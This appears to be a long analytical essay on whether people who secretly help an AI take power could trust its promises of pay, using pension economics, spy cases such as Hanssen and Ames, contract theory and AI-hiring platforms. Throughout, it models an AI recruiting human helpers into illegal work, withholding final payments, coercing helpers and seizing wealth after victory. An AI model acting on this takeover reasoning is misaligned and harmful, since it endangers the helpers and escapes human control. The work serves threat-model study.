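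The protection covers what workers have earned so far, which can be much less than they expect. Suppose a plan pays 1 per cent of final salary for each year of service. A worker with 20 years' service and a $50,000 salary has earned a pension of $10,000 a year. If they stay until their salary reaches $80,000, those 20 years will be worth $16,000 a year. An employer that ends the plan today owes only the smaller pension, and Gokhale and colleagues explain that it may keep any extra money it had set aside for the larger one. They report that several studies found some evidence that hostile takeovers led to such terminations, though other evidence suggested otherwise.

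Employers also honour some promises that the law does not enforce. Shleifer and Summers note that much of what American retirees received was medical and insurance benefits that no contract guaranteed. After the inflation of the late 1970s, most plans with fixed benefits raised their payments, though they were not obliged to. Shleifer and Summers attribute this mainly to decency among managers, but concede that some managers may have wanted a reputation for generosity. A firm that keeps hiring has reason to want that reputation. After Trans Union merged with another company, almost all the former employees who gave interviews said they had learned never to trust a large corporation again. One wanted a share of ownership in her next job, because she had seen employees get nothing out of the merger.

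An AI's helper would lack nearly all of these supports. No court would hear the helper's claim, a problem spies and wartime agents have also faced, so the helper could not sue for unjust dismissal or enforce a promise of severance pay. No trustee would hold the money. Insurers would not cover a debt for helping with a crime, and the government that guarantees ordinary pensions would be the AI's opponent. The AI might still pay because it needed to recruit others or because it was decent. Employers may have the same reasons to pay retired workers, but American law still requires them to set pension money aside.

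As with a funded pension, a helper could insist that money leave the AI's control before the last stage begins. This is a form of advance payment, which a later section covers. The other option is to rely on the relationship alone, and economists have worked out how much pay that can support.

### What remains when no one enforces the wage

Bentley MacLeod and James Malcomson showed in 1989 that an employment contract can be self-enforcing only if continuing the job is worth more to the two sides together than ending it, by enough to outweigh what either side could gain by cheating. Either side can receive this surplus. If the worker gets it, as a wage better than any available elsewhere, the threat of dismissal motivates the worker. If the employer gets it, the employer can credibly promise a bonus, because it would lose a profitable employee if it refused to pay.

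Jonathan Levin's *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003) shows that pay that depends on good faith can't exceed the value both sides still expect from the relationship. If the AI in the running example must decide whether to pay before it knows whether it will need another stage, and the probability that it will is *p*, the joint gain still to come is 6*p*/(1 − *p*). This must be at least 4, the helper's cost, so *p* must be at least 0.4, the same minimum as in the random-ending model.

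The same arithmetic limits how much a helper can safely let the AI owe. At *p* = 0.8 and a wage of 6, the AI expects four more stages and gains 4 from each, so it will pay at most 16 to keep the helper. It would pay one missed wage together with the one now due, a total of 12, but not three wages at once, a total of 18. It would pay a debt of 1,000 while the work was still going on only if it expected the helper to do at least 250 more stages.

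Lazear's rising wage fails this test. After year three, the employer in the table expects only losses from keeping the worker, 2 in year four and 4 in year five, so the relationship alone gives it no reason to continue. Akerlof and Katz observe that models in which employers are untrustworthy and workers live forever predict no deferred pay, whereas real firms do offer pensions. The law, or the employer's reputation among other workers, must therefore give it a reason to keep its promise. An AI's helper might be able to rely on the second of these, reputation, for a time.

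These calculations assume that a worker who goes unpaid will quit, but recent evidence from Lagos, Nigeria, where courts do little to enforce wages, suggests that many don't. Musa and Sonnenstuhl (2025), in *Working Without Wages*, surveyed 1,279 current and former employees there and found that 30 per cent had experienced delayed or unpaid wages. Only 19 per cent had left the job in response, and 1 per cent had tried to recover the money through legal channels.

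Musa and Sonnenstuhl then set up a firm that paid people to label images, and hired 600 workers. Some accepted terms that stated a 10 to 50 per cent chance of not being paid in a given pay period, and the researchers chose at random which of these workers' wages to delay. Workers who were owed money did not retaliate. They labelled images slightly more accurately, completing 5.6 per cent more tasks without a mistake, and were absent no more often than before. The effect came from people with few other options, who apparently worked harder to keep their jobs and collect what they were owed.

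Among people who had not been looking for a job, the firm's offer of reliable pay raised the share who accepted by 11 percentage points, or about a quarter. Among people who had answered the firm's job advertisements, over 95 per cent accepted whatever the terms. Musa and Sonnenstuhl estimate that withholding wages lowers a firm's productivity in this setting by about 0.2 per cent, which gives it almost no reason to stop. They expect the loss to be larger where workers are harder to replace.

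This weakens a central part of the case for staged payment. In the five-stage contract, the AI paid for stage one because missing that payment would have lost it the 16 it expected from the other four stages. If the helper had only a 19 per cent chance of leaving, as in Lagos, the expected loss would be about 3, and the AI would do better to keep the 6. The AI prefers to pay only if the chance of leaving is above 37.5 per cent. The Lagos figure covers late wages as well as wages that never came, and a late wage is a weaker reason to quit, so the figure may understate how often people leave after an outright refusal to pay.

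But a helper's position could be worse than that of a worker in Lagos. Somebody who has already broken the law for an AI may find it hard to go back to ordinary work, and can't complain without confessing. Each unpaid stage also adds to the sum they would give up by leaving. Staged payment protects only a helper who will stop after the first missed instalment and has somewhere else to go.

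## Spies and wartime helpers promised pay that no court enforces

Spies resemble an AI's helpers more closely than ordinary employees do. They work in secret, often break the law of the country they live in, and have no court to turn to if their sponsor stops paying. But their sponsors are usually governments that expect to keep recruiting for decades, which gives them more reason to pay than an AI close to victory would have. Court judgments, FBI affidavits and a Senate report record what a few of these sponsors promised, what they delivered, and how they behaved once the spy could provide nothing more.

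### Two hundred dollars a month

In July 1861 William Lloyd agreed with President Lincoln to go behind Confederate lines, count troops, obtain plans of forts and report back, for $200 a month. He stayed for the whole Civil War but received only his expenses when it ended, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Totten v. U.S.* (1876). At the agreed rate, he would have earned about $9,000 over nearly four years. Lloyd's usefulness ended with the war, and Lincoln, who had made the promise, died within days of the main Confederate surrender.

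Monthly pay should have protected Lloyd, because he could have stopped work after the first missed payment. He kept working for what was in practice deferred pay, perhaps because a spy behind enemy lines has no safe way to collect a wage.

The administrator of Lloyd's estate sued for the salary. The Court had no doubt that Lincoln could make such a contract, or that a president could lawfully pay the debt from a fund under his control. It objected to the lawsuit because both sides must have understood that they could never speak of the arrangement, so suing over it would break the agreement. Spies would have to accept whatever "those who dispense that fund may award". The payer therefore decides the amount after the spy has finished the work.

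### Security for life

In *Tenet v. Doe* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same rule to a much larger promise. A married couple, using the names John and Jane Doe, said that they had spied for the CIA during the Cold War. By their account, he was a senior diplomat of a hostile country and they wanted to defect, but CIA agents persuaded them to stay at their posts and spy for a fixed period in return for passage to the United States and "financial and personal security for life". The government neither confirmed nor denied this account, and no court has tested it.

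The CIA kept paying the Does after they left their posts and were no longer useful as spies. The Los Angeles Times (2005) reported that, according to the suit, the agency brought them to the United States in 1987, gave them new identities and housing, and paid for John Doe's schooling. It also gave him a résumé that got him a job at a Seattle bank, and paid the couple as much as $27,000 a year. They became American citizens. The agency reduced the stipend as his salary rose, and he eventually agreed to go without it while he was working.

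In 1997 he lost his job after a merger. He was in his late fifties, and he said the CIA's restrictions on the jobs he could take kept him from finding another. He asked the agency to resume its support, and it refused. By the Does' account, it first wrote that it no longer had the funds, and later told them that "the benefits previously provided were adequate for the services rendered". The CIA's director and a panel of former officials rejected their appeals.

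The Does kept everything the CIA had already given them, including their citizenship, their new names and the husband's education. They lost the support that depended on someone at the agency deciding, years later, to pay again. The promise was vague, which made it easier for the agency to refuse. JURIST's *Supreme Court says secrecy requirement stops former spies suing CIA for support* (2005) reports assurances that the agency would "always be there", which could mean a pension for life or help settling down.

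Two lower courts let parts of the case proceed. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed them, ruling that nobody can sue, on any legal theory, if the case depends on proving a secret spying relationship with the government. It feared that even a small chance of exposure would make sources "close up like a clam", and that former spies might threaten lawsuits to extract settlements.

This reasoning accounts for how disclosure affects recruitment but not for how unenforceable promises do. A recruit who knows about *Totten* has reason to discount any future benefit the CIA promises. Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, came close to this point when he wrote that the national interest might sometimes be better served if courts could enforce such commitments, with procedures to protect secrets, and that Congress could change the rule. The commitment problem may hurt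 the payer too, since a sponsor that could bind itself might recruit for less money. The rule also hides most broken promises from later recruits, so the sponsor has less reason to worry about its reputation.

### Cash in hand and money in Moscow

Robert Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence agent, began selling secrets to the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, in October 1985. *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint, Arrest Warrant and Search Warrants*, the FBI's sworn account of the case by Stefan Pluta, lists each payment. Hanssen sent a box of documents before he was paid and asked for $100,000. The KGB left $50,000 for him under a footbridge in a Virginia park.

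Hanssen and the KGB then settled into something close to staged payment. On an agreed evening he left documents at a hiding place, and the KGB collected them and left cash. The KGB prepared the money before reading that night's documents, so each payment in effect rewarded earlier deliveries and encouraged the next. The payments were $35,000 to $40,000 in 1990 and fell to between $10,000 and $20,000 in 1991, after he had told the KGB that a promotion would keep him travelling for a year. In May 1989 the package held no money, only a promise to pay next time. Hanssen kept working, and in August the KGB left $30,000.

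The KGB also put money aside for Hanssen in a Moscow bank. It deposited $100,000 in September 1987, $50,000 in August 1988 and $50,000 in August 1989, and told him that the first sum would earn 6 to 7 per cent interest. In 1999 the SVR, the Russian service that had taken over the KGB's foreign work, wrote to him that the total had reached about $800,000. At 7 per cent, the three deposits would have grown to only about $430,000. The Russians may have added money that Pluta does not list, earned a higher return, or written down a bigger number, and Hanssen had no way to check.

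In May 1989 he had tried to get the money out of the KGB's control by proposing a Swiss account. The KGB refused on 7 August, and ten days later credited him with another $50,000 in Moscow. When the subject came up again in 2000, the SVR replied that a transfer to Zurich was too risky because nobody could now hide where the money came from. That was a real danger for a spy, so the refusals do not prove bad faith, but they left the money where the payer could withhold it.

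Hanssen did not believe the deposit was real. In June 2000 he wrote that the money was "not really 'put away for you' except in some vague accounting sense", and told the Russians not to patronise him. In November he called it "an accounting notation at best", to be made real at some uncertain future date, and added, "We do the same." He was joking with them and still arguing for a Swiss transfer, so he may have exaggerated his doubts. But his opinion of such promises is worth more than most people's, because he was a qualified accountant who had spent much of his career studying how intelligence services run their agents.

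*An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 1994) describes how Ames, a CIA officer with access to the agency's Soviet cases, asked the KGB for $50,000 in April 1985, when he was in debt. He later said that he had meant to do it only once. The KGB paid in May. In June, without any promise of more money, he gave it documents identifying more than ten of the most important Soviet sources working for the CIA and FBI.

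Once the KGB had those names, it could have paid Ames nothing more for them. But it gave him between $20,000 and $50,000 at most meetings, and late in 1985 it told him it would hold a further $2 million for him. Ames said this promise "sealed his cooperation". The KGB had good reason to be generous, because he still worked at the CIA and could deliver much more. By May 1989 it reported having paid him about $1.8 million and set aside $900,000 in Moscow. The $900,000 was less than half of the promised $2 million, though the KGB may already have paid out part of that sum.

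| | Robert Hanssen | Aldrich Ames |
|---|---|---|
| First request | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| First payment | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Paid in hand | Over $600,000 in cash and diamonds | About $1.8 million by May 1989, perhaps $2.5 million by 1994 |
| Said to be held in Moscow | About $800,000 in 1999 | $900,000 in May 1989 |
| End of usefulness | Moved in January 2001 to a job that, he wrote, lacked regular access to counterintelligence information | Arrested in February 1994 |

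### Being free to collect

Hanssen knew that he had reached the last period of his spying for the Russians. In January 2001 the FBI, which by then suspected him, moved him to a newly created job where it could watch him. On 18 February he left the Russians a letter in a park, telling them that "my greatest utility to you has come to an end" (Pluta, 2001, *Affidavit in Support of Search Warrants*). Agents arrested him as he walked out of the park. Six days earlier they had found $50,000 that the Russians had left for him at another hiding place. Because of the arrest, nobody learned whether the Russians would have paid him after reading the letter.

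Ames received a life sentence and agreed to forfeit the proceeds of his spying, which put anything still held in Moscow out of his reach whether or not the Russians meant to pay it. Both men lost their deferred pay, but neither case shows that the sponsor defaulted.

This loss matters even when the payer is honest. Suppose that the helper in the five-stage contract faces a 10 per cent risk of arrest in each stage, that the cost of 4 per stage already covers the harm of arrest, and that the AI is certain to pay. The helper will work 4.1 stages on average, at a cost of 16.4. With 6 paid after each completed stage, the helper expects to collect 22.1 and gain 5.7. If the AI holds back all 30 until the end, the helper has a 59 per cent chance of still being free to collect it, so the promise is worth 17.7 and the expected gain falls to 1.3. A court that confiscated the earlier wages, as happened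 to Ames, would narrow the difference between the two schedules.

Prompt payment can also endanger a helper, because money attracts attention. Hanssen complained in his second letter that he could not easily spend, store or invest more than $100,000 without setting off "drug money" warnings. He asked for diamonds instead, and eventually for an escape plan. Ames split his deposits to keep each one below the $10,000 at which banks had to file a report, and told colleagues that his wife's family was rich. He also bought a $540,000 house with cash on a salary of less than $70,000. A helper can therefore have a good reason to let the payer hold some of the money, and the payer can use that reason to keep control of it.

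### Who accepts a promise

Rebel armies also make promises that no court will enforce. Jeremy Weinstein, a political scientist, argued in *Resources and the Information Problem in Rebel Recruitment* (2005) that how a group pays affects who joins it. Its leaders cannot see which volunteers are committed to the cause. A group with minerals to sell or a foreign backer can offer money or loot immediately, and it attracts many opportunists. A group without such resources must promise rewards that come only if it wins, and it relies on shared beliefs, ethnicity or personal ties to make those promises believable. The wait discourages people who want quick pay, so those who join tend to be committed.

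Rebels who waited years for a reward are therefore weak evidence that a promise is enough for a helper who is working for the pay. Many would have fought for little or nothing, and some had ties to their leaders that gave them grounds for trust.

Weinstein's argument may also explain why a payer with plenty of cash would add a deferred reward. Recruits who come for money may leave, or inform on the payer, when somebody offers them more. An AI that hired such people would want them to have something to lose by doing so, much as the KGB wanted Ames to keep working after he had paid off his debts. The reward works only on helpers who believe in it, so an AI would gain most by promising it to the people least likely to doubt the promise.

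### The agents who never appear in court

We can't tell from these cases how often sponsors break their promises. An agent who retired, received the agreed money and escaped detection has no reason to sue and a duty to stay silent. Lloyd's estate and the Does went to court because payments were missing, and the public knows what the KGB paid Hanssen and Ames because the FBI caught them. The sample probably makes sponsors look less reliable than they are, although it also leaves out some of the worst outcomes, because agents who died in the field or could not reach a court did not sue either.

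The years of support that the Does received after 1987 are the clearest example here of a sponsor paying after it no longer needed its helpers, and they became public only because the support stopped. Such resettlement was probably not rare. A provision dating from 1949 lets the American government admit a limited number of people each year, with their close families, for national security or intelligence purposes, even if ordinary immigration rules would exclude them. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that this provision does not oblige the CIA to support them afterwards.

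Edward Lee Howard seems at first to be a similar case on the Soviet side. The CIA dismissed him in 1983, and he is believed to have told the KGB in 1985 what he knew. That September he evaded FBI surveillance and fled. He eventually settled in the Soviet Union, which gave him refuge even though he had no access left to sell. American authorities had still not caught him in 1994.

Howard was still useful to the KGB, however. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the KGB deliberately spread the story that he was mainly to blame for the losses Ames caused. The FBI could not question Howard and rule him out while he was out of reach. Sheltering him also showed other agents that they would have somewhere to run, when both Ames and Hanssen were spying for the KGB.

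## Paying in advance and paying in small steps

The KGB could refuse to hand over the money it had set aside for Hanssen in Moscow, but it could not withhold cash he had already collected from a Virginia park. A helper who doubts an AI's promises might therefore ask to be paid first. But the AI can foresee that the helper may then leave without doing the work, just as the helper can foresee that the AI may not pay.

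### Paying before each stage

The five-stage contract also fails with a selfish helper if the AI pays 6 at the start of each stage. At stage five, the helper receives the last 6 and can then do work that costs 4 or leave. No later payment depends on the work, so the helper leaves. The AI foresees this and doesn't make the fifth payment. The helper then has no reason to do the fourth stage's work after taking the fourth payment, and the same reasoning applies back to the first stage, as it did when the AI paid afterwards.

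If nobody knows which stage is the last, a deal is possible. Suppose the AI needs another stage with probability *p* after each one, and never again pays a helper who has left with its money. Write *U* for what the helper expects to gain, counting from the start of a stage and including that stage's wage *w*:

*U* = *w* − 4 + *pU*, which gives *U* = (*w* − 4) / (1 − *p*)

Once the helper has the wage, it can leave at no cost, or work at a cost of 4 and keep the chance *p* of gaining *U* again. The helper therefore works if *pU* is at least 4, which simplifies to *pw* ≥ 4. This is the same condition as in the random-ending model, where the AI paid after the work. The AI gains 10 − *w* from each stage and so accepts any wage up to 10, so a deal again exists only if *p* is at least 0.4.

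The order of payment changes who loses at the end of the relationship. An AI that pays after the work will keep the last wage if it already knows it needs nothing more from the helper. If the AI pays first, a helper who learns before it does that the relationship is over, perhaps because they plan to move abroad, will collect one more wage and leave. The table compares the possibilities at *p* = 0.8 and a wage of 6.

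| When the AI pays | Who learns in time to cheat that the stage is the last | Wages that can work | Helper's expected gain | AI's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the work | The AI | 5 to 10 | 4 | 26 |
| After the work | Nobody | 4 to 8 | 10 | 20 |
| Before the work | Nobody | 5 to 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Before the work | The helper | 4 to 8 | 14 | 10 |

All four arrangements need *p* to be at least 0.4. The gains in the last row add up to 24 instead of 30 because nobody does the work in the last stage. An AI that keeps the last wage moves 6 from the helper to itself, but a helper who skips the last stage also wastes the joint gain of 6 that the stage would have produced.

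The AI, rather than the helper, usually knows when it will stop needing help, because it knows about the robot or the replacement. In that case, being paid first is worth 6 to the helper, the difference between the first and third rows.

### One payment for the whole job

If the AI pays all 30 at the start, the helper saves 20 by leaving immediately and gives up no later payment. Employers face the same problem when they pay a new worker a signing bonus. They often protect themselves with a *clawback*, a contract term that requires a worker who leaves too soon to repay some or all of the bonus.

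If the helper had to repay 6 for each stage left undone, they would spend 4 on each stage, even stage five, to avoid losing 6. This clawback gives a lump sum the same incentives as staged payment, and it also gives the helper a reason to complete the last stage. It works because a court can make the helper repay.

To enforce a clawback, an AI would have to rely on its own power to hurt the helper or seize the money. If the helper has already received all 30, the AI must threaten a loss greater than the cost of the remaining work, which is 20 at the start and 4 by stage five. The threat has the same weakness as a promise, because the AI may gain nothing by carrying it out once the helper has left. Reporting the helper to the police, for example, could lead the police to the AI. The threat is more believable if other helpers would hear whether the AI carried it out.

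A believable threat is worse for the helper. If the AI can impose a loss of 20 on anyone who stops working, it can keep an unpaid helper working as easily as a paid one, so after the first stage it could demand the other four without paying. Staged payment protects the helper only if they are free to stop after a missed instalment, and the threat removes that freedom. An AI that hands over 30 without apparent concern either considers the sum trivial or can coerce the helper, and the helper needs to know which of these is true.

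### What an advance is worth if the AI wins

Money in hand is safe from a default but not from a payer who later controls the banks. Let *q* be the chance that the AI wins while the helper still has the money, and *r* the share of its value that the helper keeps afterwards. An unspent advance of 100 is then worth

100(1 − *q*) + 100*qr*

At *q* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.2, that is 50 + 10, or 60. *r* can be low even if the AI confiscates nothing, since the helper would lose just as much if the currency collapsed or there was little left to buy with it.

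The same numbers can also be used to value a reward paid only at the end. In the table, the AI either pays 100 now or promises to pay 100 after victory. If it has a 20 per cent chance of keeping that promise, the promise is worth the same as 20 paid now.

| Chance that the AI wins | Value of 100 paid now and saved | Value of 100 promised after victory |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92 | 2 |
| 50% | 60 | 10 |
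| 90% | 28 | 18 |

The two columns always differ by 100(1 − *q*), the money the helper keeps if the AI loses. At even odds, the AI would have to promise 600 after victory to match an advance of 100. But when victory is nearly certain, an advance the helper saves is hardly better than a promise, because the value of both depends on how a victorious AI treats people who can do nothing for it.

Spending the money quickly avoids the discount. If a helper spends half of the 100 at once and saves the rest, the payment is worth 80, provided the purchases are worth what they cost and the AI cannot take them back. A secret helper may find it difficult to spend quickly, as Hanssen did with his cash. Saved money is also at risk if the AI loses. If the authorities had an even chance of finding and confiscating it in that case, saving all 100 would make the payment worth only 35.

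The same discount applies to staged wages. If savings are worth 60 per cent of face value, a saved wage of 6 is worth 3.6 to the helper, less than the 4 the work costs, even if the AI never misses a payment. The wage would have to rise to about 6.7 to cover that cost. An AI that confiscated wealth would presumably also take the savings of people who had refused to help it, so the discount isn't a penalty for helping. But it means money buys less help as the AI's victory becomes more likely.

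### Dividing the work into smaller parts

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining, suggested in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that two people who distrust each other can divide a large exchange into many small ones. In his example, each is willing to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever gives first risks being cheated. If they alternate small gifts instead, each can test the other while never risking more than one small gift.

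The helper could ask to split the job into smaller steps. Fifty steps that each cost 0.4 and pay 0.6 add up to the same job as five stages, but the helper never has more than 0.4 at risk. Backward induction still applies, however, if both sides know that step fifty is the last.

Pitchford and Snyder (2004), in *A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment*, worked out what a schedule of staged payments must look like when no contract is possible. In their model, a seller spends money on something that benefits only the buyer, who can keep the benefit without paying. If the seller finishes the project before the buyer pays, the buyer pays nothing, so the seller never starts. They then let the seller invest a little at a time, with the buyer repaying each part. After each repayment, there is a fixed chance that outside events will end the relationship.

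The buyer now repays in order to get the next part of the investment, so the arrangement unravels if either side knows which instalment is the last. The instalments must also shrink, because the buyer has less left to lose by cheating as the project nears completion. In the paper's numerical example, with a 10 per cent chance of a breakdown after each instalment, the first instalment is 0.20 of the ideal investment and produces 70 per cent of the greatest possible joint gain. If the relationship lasts for five instalments, they add up to 0.49 of the ideal investment and produce 91 per cent of that gain. As the chance of breakdown approaches zero, the result approaches the best possible.

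The same method applies to the five-stage job, which costs the helper 20, is worth 50 to the AI and pays 30 in total. Suppose the two sides can divide the job wherever they like, at the same rate of pay, and that there is a 10 per cent chance of a breakdown after each payment. The AI pays only if the payment is no more than it expects to gain from the remaining work. The largest steps that meet this condition each take a third of the work that is left, so the first payment is 10. If the relationship continues, the AI expects to gain 11.1 from the rest of the job. The chance of that is 90 per cent, so its expected gain when it pays is 10, just enough to make paying worthwhile.

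| Step | Cost to the helper | Payment | Helper's total if the AI defaults on this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 10.0 | −6.7 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 6.7 | −1.1 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 4.4 | +2.6 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 3.0 | +5.1 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 2.0 | +6.7 |

The sequence continues without end. At the start, the helper expects to gain 8.3 and the AI 16.7. They miss out on the remaining 5 of the possible joint gain of 30 because the relationship sometimes breaks down before the job is finished.

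A helper who asks for more money has to accept smaller steps, because a higher price leaves the AI with less to gain from continuing. If the AI paid only what the work cost, each step could cover 56 per cent of the remaining work instead of a third. For this reason, the best schedule that Pitchford and Snyder find repays the seller's costs exactly and leaves all the profit to the buyer, so the arrangement that makes the payer most trustworthy is a poor one for the helper.

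### When the steps cannot keep shrinking

Pitchford and Snyder assume that dividing the work into steps causes no loss. But a secret helper must contact the AI at each step, which carries some risk. Suppose each handover carries an expected loss of 0.5. By the ninth step of the schedule above, the joint gain from the work is only 0.4, so neither side would go through with it. Both can work this out in advance, which gives the job a known last step and brings back the unraveling.

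Some work can't be divided. A helper can't partly let the AI into a building, and half a password is useless. In such cases the only way to create smaller steps is to add smaller tasks afterwards, which protects the helper only if the AI really wants those tasks done.

The economist Roy Radner showed in 1980 that firms competing for a long but limited time can keep prices high for most of it if each is satisfied with coming close to its best possible result. His argument offers a way around the problem of the last step. The AI in the five-stage contract gains 6 by withholding the final payment, which is 30 per cent of its expected profit of 20. With fifty equal steps, the gain is 0.6, or 3 per cent. On the shrinking schedule, the thirteenth payment is less than 0.1. If the schedule stopped there, an AI that ignored gains below 0.1 could be relied on to make every payment, because cheating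 would gain it less than that at every step.

People often ignore small sums because working out how to get them is a nuisance. Software has less reason to, since the calculation takes it almost no effort. In Affonso's tests of language models, Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in the final round, although only a few points depended on it. But the game offered nothing except points, so the result is a reason for concern, not proof that an AI would cheat a helper out of a few dollars.

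Shrinking the final step limits the damage. At the usual rate of pay, the helper still needs a two in three chance that the AI will pay, whether the step costs 4 or 0.04, but loses very little by being wrong about the smaller one. Radner's argument doesn't work for a terminal reward of 1,000, because the AI would gain fifty times its profit from the whole job by withholding it.

### Starting small

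The economist Joel Watson studied a different reason to divide an exchange, in two articles published in 1999 and 2002. In his models, neither partner knows whether the other wants lasting cooperation or will eventually cheat, so they do best to start with low stakes and raise them over time. If they start small enough, partners who want to cooperate can do so however suspicious they are at first.

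Watson's partners start small because they don't know whom they are dealing with. Pitchford and Snyder's instalments start large and shrink because their seller knows exactly what the buyer is like and worries only about how much the buyer still has to lose. A cautious helper has both problems, and could begin with a small job, move to larger ones once the AI has paid, and return to smaller ones toward the end.

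A helper learns little from being paid for a small early job, except that the AI has money and a way to send it, because a selfish AI protecting its reputation would pay too. A payment due when the AI has little left to gain is a better test, but the helper can't arrange one without risking something.

Watson's first article lets the partners renegotiate their schedule of rising stakes as they go, while his second assumes they can bind themselves to it. The helper's situation is closer to the one in the first article, because after making a few payments as promised, an AI can propose skipping ahead to the large job, and the helper will have more reason to agree than before.

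### Which side should wait for its reward

The theory of self-enforcing agreements often recommends delaying rewards, which seems to favour an AI that would rather pay later. In *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, Ray (2002) studied a long relationship in which only one side can break the current agreement. The other side always carries out the current agreement but can refuse to begin a new one. Ray proved that any efficient arrangement must eventually reach the terms that are best for the side that can break agreements.

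The side that could gain by breaking the agreement gets its rewards late, because the prospect of them gives it a reason to keep its word in the meantime. Ray's main example is an employee who can take the wage and shirk. At first the employee is paid only enough to make up for the effort, and the hours grow longer. Later the employee receives the whole profit. Ray also cites a 1994 model by Jonathan Thomas and Tim Worrall, in which a country can seize a foreign company's investment and the gains shift toward the country over time.

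When the AI pays after the work, it is the side that can cheat, because the helper has already performed and, if the AI doesn't pay, can only refuse the next stage. Ray's result then implies that the helper's gains should come early and the AI's late, so wages should start high and fall.

Suppose *p* is 0.5 and the AI must decide whether to pay before it knows whether it will need another stage. A constant wage can't exceed 5, because the AI would keep anything larger. If the wage is instead 4 from stage two onwards, an AI that needs a second stage can expect to gain 12 in all from that point. The chance of needing one is one half, so the AI will pay up to 6 for stage one to keep the helper. The helper's expected gain is 2 whether the wage stays at 5 or falls from 6 to 4, but with falling wages the helper has all of it after one stage. The AI's larger stake in the future also allows a more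 demanding first job, one that costs the helper up to 6 rather than 5.

If the AI pays before the work, the helper becomes the side that might cheat, by taking the money and leaving. The helper's gains should therefore come late, so the AI should start with small advances and increase them. Lazear's argument for rising wages rests on the same reasoning, since the worker is the side that might cheat. If the AI pays after the work, the AI is the side that might cheat, so also offering rising wages delays the wrong side's reward.

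Ray assumes that the two sides don't value the future so highly that every sensible schedule would work. The delay also disappears if the side that can cheat has all the bargaining power, because it gets its best terms from the start. An AI that could easily replace the helper would have that power, so the helper would get no early reward for trusting it.

Each of these results depends on a different assumption about who can be held to what.

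| Result | Schedule | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Schelling | Many small exchanges | No binding promise, but both sides must value the exchanges still to come |
| Pitchford and Snyder | Large steps first, then ever smaller ones | No binding promise, but neither side may know which step is the last |
| Radner | Cooperation until close to a known end | No binding promise, but both sides must overlook small gains |
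| Watson | Small steps first, then larger ones | In the 2002 article, both sides must be able to commit to the schedule |
| Ray | Late rewards for the side that can cheat | The other side must carry out the current agreement |
| Lump sum with a clawback | Everything at the start | A court must be able to make the helper repay |

A terminal reward fits none of these rows. Ray's row comes closest, but a terminal reward delays the helper's gain, and the AI is the side that can cheat when the reward is due.

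### How AI agents pay people now

Platforms where software hires people use a simpler arrangement, in which a third party holds the money and the worker receives a single payment after the work. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 tasks publicly listed on RentAHuman on 20 February 2026, about two weeks after its launch. Of these, 86.5 per cent paid a fixed price and the rest an hourly rate. Excluding two joke offers of about a million dollars, pay ranged from $1 to $1,000 per worker, with a median of $25, and more than a third of the tasks paid under $10. Some tasks offered hundreds of places at the same price, so each worker did one small job and did not expect another.

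According to RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task*, the client reviews the worker's proof, approves it and then releases the payment from escrow. Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains* reports that the platform adds an 18 per cent fee to the client's bill, so the client pays $118 for a task advertised at $100 and the worker receives the full $100.

At that rate, a wage of 6 would cost the AI in the running example 7.08, and its gain from each stage would fall from 4 to 2.92. Over five stages it would gain 14.6 instead of 20. Backward induction predicts a gain of zero without escrow, so a selfish AI would pay the fee if an escrow agent could settle the last payment.

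Escrow solves the last-payment problem only if the payer can't get the money back by rejecting good work. On RentAHuman, the client judges the proof. The payer also makes the first decision on RigorLoop (2026), a newer marketplace for expert reviews of research, but has to go through the company's dispute process to contest the work. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a lawyer's commentary, notes that it is unclear whether an unpaid worker's contract is with the developer, the account holder or the platform. According to Clubic, RentAHuman's terms make the client responsible, but a worker would still have to pursue that client, possibly in another country, to recover $25.

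Mehta and Deshkumar found signs that some workers go unpaid. Of the 37 tasks marked as completed, 35 had no worker recorded. The platform lets a client close a task manually, so a client could ask applicants to send proof of the work with their applications, take the result and close the task without accepting anyone. One of the researchers applied for a task to follow an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot. The client never accepted the application or paid.

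The evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that clients exploit this gap widely and systematically. Clients might instead have closed tasks that nobody had done, or paid workers outside the platform, and a single unpaid application isn't enough to establish how common the practice is. But the gap is real, and it leaves the worker in much the same position as the helper in the last period, because the client has no recorded obligation to pay.

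Later accounts suggest that finding paid work is a more common problem. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes a WIRED reporter who asked for only $5 an hour and made no money in two days. He took a taxi to pick up flyers, which he would be paid 50 cents each to put up, and was told on arrival that they weren't ready. iProfesional reports that four people who had offered their services on the site had received no tasks from an AI. Some workers do get paid. Pérez Colomé reports that an artist in Budapest paid someone $70 to hold up a sign for two hours, and a worker in Porto earned €9 for walking in circles outside the city hall.

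Many of these payers are people. Two thirds of the tasks that Mehta and Deshkumar collected came through the website, which people use in a browser, and one third came through channels that were built for software but that people can also use. The platform's labels did little to distinguish people from agents, since 300 of the 303 tasks were labeled "human". Even when an agent chooses the worker and approves the proof, it is spending a client's money, so its payment record shows little about how an AI would treat its own debts.

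## Where the last period falls for an AI that expects to win

Ordinary jobs can end because a firm closes, a war ends or a spy loses access to secrets. A job helping an AI take power also ends if the plan works. The AI stops needing people once it can run and defend itself without them, and its helpers are working to bring that about.

### How the helper's work lowers *p*

Suppose the helper in the running example is setting up robots that will eventually do the same work. After stage one, the chance *p* that the AI needs another stage is 0.8, and each further stage lowers it by 0.1. The wage is 6. As in the random-ending model, the AI pays only after it knows it needs another stage.

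| Stage | Chance that the AI needs another stage afterwards | Wage at which this stage alone breaks even | Expected gain from this stage onward, at a wage of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 5 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 5.7 | −1.1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 6.7 | −1.9 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 8 | −2.5 |
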